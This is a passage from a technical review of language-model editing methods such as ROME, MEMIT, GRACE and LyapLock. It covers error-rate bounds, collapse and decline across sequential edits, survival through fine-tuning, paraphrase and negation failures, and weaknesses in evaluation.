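A developer can bound a gate's error rate without knowing its geometry. If a fixed gate never fires on $n$ independent prompts from $D$, the calculation used for the ten neighbourhood prompts, $(1 - p)^n = 0.05$, limits the true rate $p$ to about $3/n$. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this formula to surgeons who report a complication rate of zero in more than 30 cases. A gate that never fires in 3,000 prompts therefore has a true rate of at most about 0.1%, at 95% confidence.

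This method works for GRACE's balls, SERAC's classifier, WISE's threshold and any future gate. It treats the whole editor as one gate, so no union bound is needed. The jet-pack in the table never fired on 19,500 Wikipedia prompts, so the combined firing rate for all 10,000 edits is below about 0.015%. A similar calculation applies if the gate fires a few times. The Llama 3 jet-pack fired on about 9 of the 10,877 other CounterFact prompts, so its rate on such prompts is below about 0.14%.

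The method has conditions that are easy to break:

- The tester must not use the sample to build the gate. Transformer-Patcher's 40,000 memories can't serve as its test prompts.
- An editor who tests 1,000 edits on the same 3,000 prompts and keeps those that never fire has selected them for passing. A bound that holds for all of them at once is about 0.33% per edit. It is simpler to draw a fresh sample after the last edit.
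- The test has to check every position at which the gate can open. The jet-pack block acts on each token, so a prompt of 500 tokens gives an edit 500 chances to fire. A test that looks only at the last token misses the other 499, and so does the selectivity theorem, which describes one hidden state per prompt.

A new edit changes the gate, so the old count no longer applies. For GRACE and the jet-pack, a tester can store the sample's hidden states at the gate's input and compare each new key with them, without running the model again.

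Counting usually gives a tighter bound than the theorem at the same sample size. The theorem is more useful before any edit exists, because one estimate of the dimension covers every prompt that someone might later edit. A developer can use that estimate to choose a layer or decide how to normalise the hidden states.

### Prompts from another source

Both bounds are for prompts drawn from $D$, and Sutton and colleagues' results change with the source of the prompts. For Mamba, the theorem's bound is about ten times higher for CounterFact prompts than for Wikipedia text, and all three jet-packs fired on CounterFact prompts but never on Wikipedia text.

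Suppose an edit about the Eiffel Tower wrongly changes the model's answers to questions about other Paris landmarks, and such questions make up 1 in 10,000 prompts in the test distribution. A sample of 3,000 prompts will contain none of them 74% of the time, and the tester will then correctly report a rate below 0.1% for that distribution. If a travel company deploys the model and 1 in 50 of its customers' prompts is about these landmarks, the edit will cause wrong answers 200 times as often as in the test distribution.

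If no prompt is more than $r$ times as common in use as in testing, the rate in use is at most $r$ times the tested rate. For the travel company, $r$ is at least 200, so a tested rate of 0.1% gives a bound of at least 20%. In practice, nobody knows $r$ for a new group of users, and sampling their actual prompts is usually easier than estimating it.

No such factor exists for prompts that someone chooses deliberately. A person who looks for a prompt inside the cap is not drawing from $D$, and a rate of 1 in a billion doesn't make that prompt harder to find. Such prompts may also come up without hostile intent. A user who has just read a wrong answer about the Eiffel Tower is likely to ask about the Louvre next. For prompts like these, the tester has to run the gate on each one or prove that it stays closed for a stated set.

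## Damage to unrelated behaviour, from one edit to thousands

Most of the guarantees discussed so far cover one edit, or one batch of edits, to an unedited model. A model in use may need corrections for months, and each new edit starts from a model that earlier edits have changed.

Let $N_0$ be the original model and $N_t$ the model after $t$ rounds of editing. Jiang and colleagues measure their strict locality requirement against $N_0$. They also say that $N_t$ should still give the new answer to every prompt from every round. They state both as goals and do not prove that any editor meets them. A guarantee composes if proving it for each edit separately also proves it for the whole sequence.

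### Which guarantees survive the next edit

An editor whose gate has a known region preserves locality over many edits. If edit $t$ changes outputs only inside a region $R_t$, the final model gives exactly the same outputs as the original on every input outside all the regions, though each edit can shrink that set of inputs. Earlier edits may not persist, since a new GRACE entry can take over a prompt that an older one had corrected.

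If each edit has a limit on how much it can change a model's output, the total change allowed grows in proportion to the number of edits. For example, if no single edit can change any next-token probability by more than 0.0005, a thousand edits could change a probability by 0.5, which is enough to replace most answers.

A check covers only the current model, so after every edit the tester has to rerun the prompts of all earlier edits. This takes about 50 million runs for 10,000 edits made one at a time, or 505,000 if the edits arrive in batches of 100. The tester should also compare each result with the original model. If a check only requires perplexity to be no more than 1% higher than before the latest edit, perplexity could grow 2.7-fold over 100 edits without failing the check.

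An editor's average score on separate edits doesn't show how much damage a sequence of edits does, because the tester restores the original weights before each new edit. If each edit spoils a random 0.1% of unrelated prompts, the editor's locality score is 99.9%. But if the edits spoil prompts independently, a sequence of 1,000 edits spoils about 63% of them.

### Collapse after one edit

A single ROME edit can ruin a model. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used ROME to make each CounterFact edit on a fresh copy of GPT-J, then measured perplexity on 50 ordinary sentences. Most copies were fine, but a few had extremely high perplexity. The 30 worst scored far below the original model on two multiple-choice tests and a word-prediction test. After an edit stating that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter, GPT-J could no longer write coherent text. Some CounterFact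 edits also made GPT-2 XL and Llama2-7b collapse, but no zsRE edit did this to GPT-J.

Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found the cause in the published code. ROME's formula uses the averaged key $k_*$ throughout. The code used it in some places and $k_o$, the key of the prompt without any opening, in others:

$$\Delta_{code} = \frac{(v_* - Wk_o)\,k_*^\top C^{-1}}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_o}$$

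The denominator is always positive when both sides use the same key, but with two different keys it can be close to zero, which makes the update very large. In the two-entry example with an identity covariance, let $k_* = (1, 1)$ and $k_o = (1, -0.9)$. The denominator is then 0.1 instead of 2, so the key (1, 0) receives 10 times the edit instead of half of it. The key $k_o$ still receives exactly one full edit, so the edited prompt can pass its test even though the edit damages the answers to other prompts.

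Gupta and colleagues wrote two corrected versions of the code. Their r-ROME uses the averaged key everywhere, and p-ROME uses the plain key everywhere. In 5,000 separate edits to GPT-J, r-ROME's updates were orders of magnitude smaller than the original code's, and its neighbourhood score was 80.62, compared with 75.8 for the original.

The correction doesn't make the difficult edits work well. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) tested C-ROME, which also uses only averaged keys for editing, on the edits that had caused collapse. The models stayed stable, but most of the edits failed because the plain prompt's key was too far from the average. Adding one of the random openings to each test prompt raised efficacy to 100%, but generalization was only 16.88% on GPT-2 XL and 32.94% on GPT-J. These cases are rare enough that r-ROME's average efficacy over all 5,000 edits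 was still 99.74%.

Collapse still appears in recent tests. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) report that single ROME edits raised the average perplexity of GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia text from 17.80 to 44.51. In the worst case they list, it reached about 21.8 million. Like Yang and colleagues, they used ROME from the EasyEdit toolkit, so mixed keys may be responsible here too, but they did not investigate this. Two newer models were much less affected on average, with perplexity rising from 9.46 to 9.59 for the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.2 and from 7.43 to 8.07 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5.

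### Decline over thousands of edits

In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested ROME, MEMIT and two other editors on GPT2-XL and two LLaMA models, tracking performance on general language tasks as edits accumulated. They concluded that editing harms general abilities. Their remedy, RECT, keeps only the entries of an update that are largest relative to the original weights and sets the rest to zero.

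r-ROME shows how much of the damage in a long sequence was due to the faulty code. The table gives scores for 5,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, made separately and then in sequence.

| Editor | Efficacy, separate | Neighbourhood, separate | Efficacy, in sequence | Neighbourhood, in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, original code | 99.92 | 75.8 | 62.43 | 52.05 |
| r-ROME | 99.74 | 80.62 | 97.92 | 59.52 |
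| p-ROME | 99.9 | 80.0 | 99.94 | 52.57 |

A model that had lost all relevant knowledge would score about 50 on these two-word comparisons, so the original code's neighbourhood score of 52.05 is close to chance. r-ROME avoided the sudden collapse and kept nearly all its edits, but its margin above chance on neighbouring facts fell by about two-thirds. Gupta and colleagues also found that performance on other language tasks still declined over long sequences of edits, and they call this an inherent limitation of ROME that their correction does not overcome.

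Whether a model collapses depends on which edits are applied as well as how many. Yang and colleagues collected the CounterFact edits that had caused collapse and applied them in sequence. Across four editors and three models, nearly every combination collapsed within a few dozen edits. They then had GPT-3.5 write new edits with similar features, which also caused widespread collapse. Testing an editor on a sequence of random edits therefore doesn't show how it will perform on the worst ones.

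### Have newer editors solved the problem?

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LyapLock*, make the strongest case that they have. LyapLock controls how far the edits have moved a layer from its original behaviour. The authors' measure is the preservation loss

$$PL(t) = \|W_t K_0 - V_0\|^2$$

Here $K_0$ holds 100,000 keys sampled from Wikipedia text, $V_0$ holds the original matrix's outputs for them, and $W_t$ is the matrix after round $t$. Older editors also try to keep this loss small in each round, but they don't limit its growth over many rounds.

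LyapLock keeps a running number $Z$, which works like a debt. After each round, it updates the number:

$$Z_{t+1} = \max\big[Z_t + a\,(PL(t) - D),\ Z_{min}\big]$$

The threshold $D$ is the loss the developer will accept, $a$ is a scaling constant and $Z_{min}$ is the minimum value of $Z$. In the next round, LyapLock minimises the error on new and old edits plus $aZ$ times the preservation loss. If the loss has been above the threshold, $Z$ rises, so the next update puts more weight on preservation. With the paper's settings, one round with a loss of twice the threshold doubles the starting weight.

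Adding up the update rule over $T$ rounds gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} PL(t) \;\le\; D + \frac{Z_{T+1} - Z_1}{aT}$$

The theorem guarantees that the long-run average loss is at most $D$ if $Z$ grows more slowly than the number of rounds, because the last term then vanishes. The appendix shows that two ways of writing this condition are equivalent, but it doesn't prove that LyapLock meets the condition.

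The condition could fail because the error on old edits is summed over all of them and so tends to grow with their number. The weight on preservation might then have to grow at the same rate. If it did, $Z/T$ would settle at a positive value instead of zero, and the average loss would stay above $D$ by a fixed amount. This is an inference from the printed objective, but in the experiments the loss stayed within the threshold for 10,000 edits.

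Even if the condition holds, the bound is far from a guarantee about what the model answers:

- It limits an average over time in the long run, so the loss after any particular edit can be higher.
- It limits a sum over 100,000 keys, so a few of them could account for most of the change.
- The threshold in the main experiments is 60 times the loss after one edit.
- The loss covers only the outputs of the edited matrices. LyapLock edits five layers of LLaMA3, and changes in the earlier ones alter the keys that reach the later ones, so the stored keys gradually go out of date.
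- Nothing in the theorem limits how much the remaining layers amplify a change before the model predicts a token.

In 2024, Sutton and colleagues proved their theorem about how often an edit with a single-neuron gate acts on other prompts. Wang and colleagues later called LyapLock the first editing framework with rigorous theoretical guarantees.

The measured results are better than one would expect from the theorem alone. Wang and colleagues made up to 10,000 CounterFact edits to the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA3, in batches of 100. Each cell gives efficacy, then the neighbourhood score, which was between 89 and 90 before editing.

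| Editor | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 81.90, 46.98 | 76.04, 46.59 | 68.45, 48.30 |
| MEMIT | 64.20, 51.40 | 62.90, 51.28 | 49.42, 51.47 |
| RECT | 65.45, 60.00 | 61.82, 50.10 | 54.58, 49.41 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.15, 69.27 | 97.30, 61.57 | 72.60, 52.98 |
| LyapLock | 99.85, 81.14 | 99.16, 73.82 | 94.61, 69.01 |

LyapLock was also the only method compared that preserved the model's performance on six general language tasks after 10,000 edits, and it still did so after 20,000. With all the other methods, performance had fallen almost to zero.

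These results don't show that the problem is solved. After 10,000 edits, LyapLock had lost about half its lead over chance on neighbouring facts, and its score had fallen at every stage. AlphaEdit, which confines its updates to directions that known facts barely use, also looked successful at 2,000 edits but was close to chance on neighbouring facts at 10,000. Wang and colleagues note that they haven't tested beyond about 20,000 edits and have done little testing on coding or mathematics.

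Tightening the threshold from 60 to 20 times the one-edit loss raised the neighbourhood score after 10,000 edits to 72.54 but lowered efficacy to 84.60, so the tradeoff remained.

The comparison with ROME is also weaker than it looks, because the baseline was probably the uncorrected code. After 5,000 edits to GPT-J, Wang and colleagues reported an efficacy of 50.48 for their ROME baseline, whereas Gupta and colleagues reported 97.92 for r-ROME. LyapLock's lead over AlphaEdit on GPT-J was also small after 5,000 edits, with a neighbourhood score of 70.66 against 68.93.

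### Changes that the usual scores miss

An edit can get a perfect locality score and still badly damage the model. Yang and colleagues describe a ROME edit to GPT-2 XL that changed the maker of the software product Motion from Apple to Microsoft. Its locality score was 1, the maximum, but the edited model's perplexity was 6,274.74. The model's accuracy on PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two options per question, was 54.6%, barely better than guessing. Another edit, which moved Vanderbilt University's headquarters from Nashville to Toronto, had a locality score of 0, but perplexity was only 68.38 and the model scored 70.8% on PIQA. The locality score for a single edit depends on very few prompts, so it can understate or overstate the damage.

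Yang and colleagues therefore recommend measuring perplexity after each edit, since running a full set of benchmarks every time would take too long. To test this, they produced 23 versions of each of three models, with perplexities ranging from normal to about 50,000. Performance on other tasks generally fell as perplexity rose. Perplexity is thus good for detecting collapse, their proposed use, but much less useful for detecting smaller changes.

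Holmov and colleagues recently used MEMIT to insert 1,000 facts into GPT-2 XL at once, and perplexity on 70,000 tokens of Wikipedia text rose only from 17.80 to 17.90. They also measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the original and edited models' predictions, which is zero only if the two models' probabilities match for every possible next token. They found that MEMIT had shifted the output distribution.

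Holmov and colleagues don't state which prompts they used to measure the divergence. If they used the edited prompts, the editor was supposed to cause a shift. They also report no locality score for these edits, so their result shows only that perplexity can stay steady while the distribution changes. The Motion edit is the direct evidence that an edit can score well on locality and still do serious damage.

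Perplexity can miss a change in a model's predictions because it depends only on the probability of the token that actually comes next in the text. Suppose the original model gives that token a probability of 0.4 and two other tokens 0.5 and 0.1. If an edit swaps the last two probabilities, perplexity at that position is unchanged, although the model's top choice is now a different token.

Perplexity is also an average. A rise from 17.80 to 17.90 means that tokens became about 0.6% less probable on average, but the same rise would result if 70 of the 70,000 tokens became about 270 times less probable and the others stayed the same. Nothing suggests that this happened in GPT-2 XL, but the two perplexity figures don't rule it out.

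MEMIT edits don't always leave perplexity steady either. The same procedure raised LLaMA-3.2's perplexity from 9.46 to 10.78, far more than a single ROME edit did.

### Whether edits survive fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a model for a new task after editing it. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects the edits in 254 combinations of model, dataset, editor, number of edits and training method. The training data, mostly common-sense questions, was unrelated to the edits. The training methods were full fine-tuning, LoRA and DoRA. LoRA freezes the model's weights and trains small additional matrices, and DoRA is a variant of it. The table shows the success rate of 1,000 zsRE edits in percent.

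| Editor and model | Before | After LoRA | After DoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 99.10 | 84.53 | 85.31 | 98.74 |
| MEMIT, GPT2-XL | 77.85 | 43.51 | 45.18 | 81.22 |
| MEMIT, Llama2 | 51.38 | 46.52 | 46.00 | 10.22 |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-J | 99.31 | 84.74 | 81.70 | 98.98 |
| AlphaEdit, GPT2-XL | 93.13 | 54.52 | 55.11 | 24.74 |
| AlphaEdit, Llama2 | 93.23 | 50.45 | 51.53 | 24.36 |

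Fine-tuning made most edits less reliable, but the size of the effect depended on the model. Full fine-tuning left GPT-J's edits almost intact and destroyed most of those in Llama2. A few edits that had failed began to work after fine-tuning, possibly because it removed other edits that conflicted with them. Fine-tuning therefore can't be relied on to preserve useful edits or to remove malicious ones.

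Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. According to the abstract, fine-tuning undid 25.27% of successful AlphaEdit edits to GPT-J. This is the result for LoRA after 10,000 zsRE edits, where the overall success rate fell from 89.81% to 49.97%. If the abstract and the success rates use the same definition of success, fine-tuning must have undone at least 44% of the successful edits.

Cheng and colleagues also report that training only the unedited layers removed more edits than training all layers. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama2 on CounterFact, edit success was 60.30% when only the unedited layers were trained and 90.55% when all layers were. This comparison is doubtful, because elsewhere the paper gives between 48.60% and 56.90% for fine-tuning all layers of the same model after the same number of edits. Still, 60.30% is a large drop from 100%, which suggests that freezing the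 edited weights doesn't protect an edit. Training the other layers changes the key that reaches the edited matrix, or how the model uses the matrix's output.

The study did not include GRACE or SERAC, but their designs suggest how fine-tuning would affect their edits. If fine-tuning changes the layers below GRACE's codebook, an edited prompt's hidden state can move outside the radius, and GRACE then stops applying the edit. SERAC's components are all separate from the base model, so fine-tuning that model would leave the edits unchanged.

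### Which guarantee would have prevented each failure

Each guarantee applies only to particular weights, so none considered here covers later training unless the edit runs outside the weights being trained. Whether a guarantee would have helped with the other failures depends on its details.

| Failure | Gate with a known region | Bound on output change | Check after every edit |
|---|---|---|---|
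| Collapse after one edit | Prevents it outside the region | Prevents it, if the bound is tight | Catches it if the list includes ordinary text as well as the edited prompt |
| Gradual decline | Prevents it outside all the regions | Prevents it only if one bound covers the whole sequence | Catches it if the comparison is with the original model |
| A shift that leaves perplexity steady | Prevents it outside all the regions | Limits its size | Catches it only on listed prompts, by comparing full distributions |
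| Loss of an earlier edit | Prevents it only if later edits can't change the gate or the stored answer | Prevents it only if the earlier answer has enough margin | Catches it if the list keeps all earlier edits |
| Loss through fine-tuning | Prevents it only if the gate and the answer don't depend on the trained weights | No, since the bound covers edits only | Catches it if someone repeats the check after training |

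LyapLock's theorem doesn't count as a bound on output change in this table because it limits only the outputs of the edited layers on sampled keys. ROME and MEMIT have no guarantee in the first two columns, so a developer who uses them has to rely on the checks in the third. These checks detect damage only after the edit, so the developer also needs a copy of the earlier weights to restore.

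## When the edit holds only for the prompt that was edited

An edit can leave the rest of the model intact and still be of little use if the new answer appears only for the exact prompt that was edited. After an edit that changes the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, the model might complete the edited prompt with "Rome" but answer a paraphrase with "Paris" and still say the tower is in France.

An edit can fail on other prompts for two reasons. The method may produce the wrong answer to a prompt listed in the specification, or the specification may omit a prompt that the editor wanted to cover. One score often combines these failures, although a better method or a proof helps only with the first, and the second requires a longer list of prompts.

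### Paraphrases, new names and long contexts

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, edited 400 CounterFact facts one at a time in Llama-2-7B. They counted a success only if the new object became the most probable answer, which is stricter than CounterFact's comparison of two words. Besides paraphrased questions, they used three tests that need some explanation:

- The rephrased-subject test keeps the question and changes only the name, for example from "Slovenia" to "Republic of Slovenia". GPT-4o-mini wrote ten new names for each subject.
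- The shuffled-subject test puts the tokens of the name in random order, which turns "Slovenia" into "ia Sloven".
- The long-context test adds 512 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text. The text presumably comes before the question, since later text can't change the key of a subject that the model has already read.

The table's last column adds REP, a small trained component that Yan and colleagues place in front of the edited matrix. The figures for new names, shuffled names and long contexts come from variants that REP was not trained on.

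| Test (% success) | ROME | MEMIT | ROME with REP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt | 100.0 | 99.3 | 100.0 |
| Paraphrased question | 63.8 | 71.9 | 66.9 |
| Rephrased subject | 62.6 | 73.4 | 75.5 |
| Shuffled subject | 13.7 | 32.0 | 28.7 |
| Long context | 89.8 | 94.3 | 91.3 |
| Related facts unchanged | 96.1 | 91.2 | 94.6 |

The long-context failures are closest to a missed specification, because ROME was designed to avoid them. It averages its key over random openings so that the edit works whatever text comes first, but about one edit in ten still fails after a long opening. Rephrased names were outside ROME's objective, which includes only one name for each subject.

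A low score on shuffled names is hardly a failure, because "ia Sloven" should not trigger the edit. Yan and colleagues accept that a shuffled name loses its meaning and use it to see how far keys move. However, the gain of up to 66.4 points in their abstract comes from shuffled names that REP was trained on. On names it was not trained on, the largest gain for Llama-2 was 22 points.

### Can one key be both stable and specific?

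Yan and colleagues trace these failures to the key. It should be stable, so that every mention of the fact gets the edit, and specific, so that no other fact does. Their argument has five steps:

1. A weight edit doesn't erase the old fact. It adds a change to the block's output, and each key receives a share of that change.
2. The new answer wins only if this push exceeds the old answer's lead plus the lead the editor wants for the new one. Against a single rival, a lead of 2.3 in score gives a probability of about 90%.
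3. The edit is stable only if every key that represents the same fact receives a large enough share.
4. The edit is specific only if no unrelated key receives a share large enough to overturn its own answer.
5. In real models, keys for the same fact are often far apart, and keys for different facts are often close together.

Suppose Rome needs a push of 5 to overtake Paris, and the key for "La Tour Eiffel" receives 0.3 of the edit's strength. The edit then needs a strength of at least 16.7. At that strength, a prompt about another landmark with a share of 0.2 receives a push of 3.3, and its answer changes to Rome if the correct city led Rome by less than that.

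The first half of step 5 has good support. Yan and colleagues compared keys at layer 5 for 100 subjects, scaling similarity so that a subject's similarity to itself is 1. A key's similarity is then the share of the edit it receives. Rephrased and shuffled names mostly scored below 0.4, and some scored no higher than random keys. With a long context, scores ranged from 0.2 to 0.9.

The evidence for the second half is weaker. Yan and colleagues searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for passages whose keys resembled those of CounterFact subjects, and kept the ten closest for each subject. The closest match for Michael Jordan was a passage ending in "Kobe", with a score of 3,898.8. These scores are on a different scale from the first set, so they don't show whether an unrelated key ever receives a larger share than a genuine rephrasing. The passages are also extreme cases, because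 they were chosen as the closest matches.

Steps 2 and 4 also need qualifying. The proof of step 2 assumes that a single attention layer connects the edit to the prediction, but the edited layer is the 5th of 32. For step 4, Yan and colleagues derive an upper limit on an unrelated key's similarity and state that a successful edit must keep the similarity below it. Their derivation shows only that staying below the limit is enough, because a key above it keeps its answer if the push points in a harmless direction. The argument explains why stability and specificity conflict, but it doesn't prove that no single key can have both.

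When its gate opens, REP moves the keys of other names for the subject towards the edited key. On Llama-2 this lowered locality by at most 1.6 points, but on Qwen2-7B the loss was far larger with some editors. With EMMET, success on unseen names rose from 70.5% to 89.2%, while locality fell from 92.5% to 76.4%. A stricter gate threshold improved locality but eventually lowered success on the other names.

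### The same argument applied to gates

Gates avoid part of the problem. GRACE applies its stored value at full strength anywhere inside a ball around the key, so a distant paraphrase doesn't require a stronger edit, and steps 1 and 2 no longer matter. But one ball can be both stable and specific only if the farthest paraphrase is closer to the key than the nearest unrelated prompt.

Suppose hidden states are points on a line, with the edited prompt at 0, the Louvre prompt at 2 and a paraphrase of the edited prompt at 3. Any ball around 0 that reaches the paraphrase also contains the Louvre prompt. If the paraphrase has its own key, balls of radius 0.5 around 0 and 3 cover the edited prompt and its paraphrase but exclude the Louvre prompt. The conflict therefore arises when each fact has only one key, and using several keys resolves it if the editor knows the paraphrases in advance.

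A learned gate such as SERAC's can instead change the distances so that the paraphrase is closer to the edited prompt than the Louvre prompt is, but it can also get this wrong. Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues report in *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* that adapters triggered by similarity apply their edits to irrelevant prompts that share words with the edited one. The Louvre prompt is such a case, since it differs from the edited prompt by two words.

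### Stricter tests of the same edits

Even on the edited prompt, an editor can score high and still fail. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang and colleagues gave five other editors the stricter test that GRACE had failed, in which a second model judges the complete answer. The table gives averages over six editors and three models, but leaves out one editor on Llama-3 because the two were incompatible.

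| Dataset | Edited prompt, usual test | Edited prompt, stricter test | Paraphrase, usual test | Paraphrase, stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 0.956 | 0.438 | 0.792 | 0.400 |
| CounterFact | 0.965 | 0.557 | 0.405 | 0.283 |
| QAEdit | 0.956 | 0.389 | 0.779 | 0.351 |

After 1,000 QAEdit edits made one at a time, fine-tuning averaged 40.5% on the stricter test and the other five editors only about 3%.

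The usual test gives the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer as it predicts each next one, a practice called teacher forcing, and scores the share of tokens it gets right. Suppose the model gets the first token of a three-token answer wrong. The test still supplies the right token, and if the model then predicts the other two correctly, it scores 0.67, even though a user would have seen a wrong answer and the method has missed its specification.

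If every token is right under teacher forcing, a model that always picks the most probable token will generate the same answer by itself, because it sees the same preceding tokens at each step. The results on Llama-3 are consistent with this. Without an instruction, fine-tuning scored 1.000 both under teacher forcing and when generating, while WISE fell from 0.908 to 0.765 when generating.

Whether an edited model stops after the correct answer depends on what the edit specification contains. Failure to stop also lowered GRACE's scores. Fine-tuned models scored 1.000 when their answers were cut to the right length and 0.202 when they had to end the answers themselves. One edited model answered a question about the first Nobel Prize in physics with "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. The edit had specified only the first few tokens of the output.

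Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, agree about teacher forcing but object to the judge. Most answers in editing datasets have fewer than five tokens, while the evaluation often lets the model write up to 512, and they argue that judging such long texts introduces bias. Their own results for about 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct show how far the choice of test matters:

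| Editor | Teacher forcing | Generated answer matches exactly | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.74 | 18.10 | 34.00 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.16 | 78.00 | 84.40 |
| RLEdit | 93.60 | 72.50 | 58.90 |
| UltraEdit | 89.88 | 58.50 | 56.60 |

The unedited model scores 45.74 with teacher forcing and 18.10 when it has to produce the exact answer itself, which means much of the first score is partial credit.

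Gu and colleagues then asked the edited models to choose between the old answer and the new one, sometimes with "uncertain" as a third option. The models often failed to choose the answer they had just generated. One wrote "DC Universe" in the open test but chose the old answer, "New Gods", in the multiple-choice test. Gu and colleagues conclude that the editing methods merely imitate the target output and leave the model's internal beliefs unchanged. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the edit often doesn't carry over to the multiple-choice form of the question.

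*Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) also finds that current tests substantially overestimate the reliability of single edits. It measured how uncertain a model's answers become when a prompt is reworded, and editing consistently raised that uncertainty.

### Negation and true-or-false questions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, changed as little of the prompt as possible. They tested nine weight editors, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, with 2,000 edits per dataset in batches of 100. One edit changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English, so the edited model should not say "English" after "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". Liu and colleagues also reversed the test by making the edit with "is not English" and then asking what the language is. In a third test,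 the model had to judge whether the edited statement was true.

These are the results for MEMIT on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The third and fourth columns show how often the model wrongly gave the edit's target word, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Normal edit and prompt | Normal edit, negated prompt | Negated edit, normal prompt | True-or-false accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 81.5 | 64.6 |
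| zsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 83.5 | 64.4 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 79.0 | 32.8 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 43.6 | 60.9 |

In Liu and colleagues' table, the nine editors gave the target word after a negated prompt in only 4.2% to 8.2% of Wiki-Counterfact cases. This contradicts their statement that all nine collapse entirely on all four datasets.

Liu and colleagues compare editing to adversarial attacks, in which a tiny change to an image makes a classifier give a wrong label. On this view, editors produce the target word in the most direct way, regardless of what the sentence means. A simpler explanation is that these editors take their key from the subject's last token, which comes before "is" or "is not". The edit therefore makes the same change to the affirmative and negated prompts, and only the later layers can distinguish them. GRACE takes its key from the prompt's last token, so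 negation changes the key, but the study did not include editors of that kind.

The tables for the negation test have no row for the unedited model, so the size of the failure is hard to judge. If the original model completes the negated sentence with "French", it already ignored the negation, and the edit only replaced one wrong completion with another. Failure on the reversed test may not be specific to editors either. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on claims labelled as fictional learn them as if they were true.

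The true-or-false accuracy is also biased towards failure, because Liu and colleagues removed statements that the model called true both before and after editing, but kept those it called true before and false afterwards. Even so, the drop is large for most editors. There is no particular reason to expect an edit that makes "English" more probable after a name to make "True" more probable after a question.

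### Implied facts

Hartvigsen and colleagues gave an example of the remaining gap when they introduced GRACE. If an edit changes the model's answer about the latest pandemic in the US from swine flu to COVID, its answer about the second-to-last pandemic stays the same, although that answer should now be swine flu.

Two benchmarks measure such failures. MQuAKE, by Zhong and co-authors (2023), consists of questions that combine an edited fact with another fact. RippleEdits, by Cohen and co-authors, tests whether an edit's consequences change with it. Editing methods did poorly on both, and researchers came to regard this kind of generalization as very difficult, as Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*.

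Ye and colleagues' explanation of this difficulty also applies to point repair. An edit requires the model to fit one sentence, but many models fit that sentence and can differ on any other prompt. For example, one may put the Eiffel Tower in Italy and another in France. The edit data doesn't determine which of these models results, so the answer depends on the editor's design and on details of the optimisation.

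MEMIT often produces a model that gives the edited object too much probability on questions the edit wasn't about. Ye and colleagues asked MEMIT-edited models about a different relation of the same subject, which for the Eiffel Tower could be who designed it. In 70% to 75% of cases, the edited object was more probable than the correct answer. When they kept the relation and changed the subject, this happened in 18% to 21% of cases. They describe the second result as virtually no overfitting, but it still affects about one prompt in five. MEMIT with a few adjusted settings beat MEMIT-LTI, an editor with constraints against this problem.

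Their more surprising claim is that the older benchmarks underestimate current models. Those tests ask the model to complete a sentence such as "The name of the position held by the father of Thomas Davis Lamb is" immediately with the final answer. Ye and colleagues instead tested edited versions of recent chat models in ordinary conversation and report that even models edited with classic methods answered a high proportion of complex questions well. A model that writes out its reasoning can first state that the tower is in Rome and then that Rome is in Italy, so the edit needs to supply only the first step.

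This is the most direct challenge to the pessimistic results on implied facts, but it offers no guarantee. The edit has to work on whatever wording the model produces midway through its answer, so paraphrases and long contexts matter more. *CRANE* (2026), a study of reasoning models that handle both images and text, found that existing editors fail on these models in three distinct ways, and that standard scores miss these failures because they don't cover the reasoning.

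### What the specification would have to contain

A proof would not have prevented most of these failures. A point repair for the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" is sound if the answer to that prompt is "Rome". It may answer "Paris" to every paraphrase and "France" to the question about the country, and the proof will still be correct. To rule this out, the editor would have to write at least the following into the specification:

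| Purpose | Prompt | Allowed answer |
|---|---|---|
| The edit itself | The Eiffel Tower is in the city of | Rome |
| Paraphrases | Which city is home to the Eiffel Tower? | Rome |
| Other names | La Tour Eiffel is in the city of | Rome |
| Other contexts | Each prompt above, after an instruction or a page of unrelated text | Rome |
| Stopping | The edited prompt followed by "Rome" | A full stop or the end of the text |
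| Negation | The Eiffel Tower is not in the city of | Anything except Rome |
| True or false | True or false: the Eiffel Tower is in Paris | False |
| Implied facts | The Eiffel Tower is in the country of | Italy |
| Other facts about the tower | The Eiffel Tower was designed by | Gustave Eiffel |
| Neighbours | The Louvre is in the city of | Paris |

With ten phrasings, five names and twenty openings, the city alone requires 1,000 prompts. Running them is quick, but a linear program needs one inequality for every rival token on every prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that comes to about 50 million inequalities.

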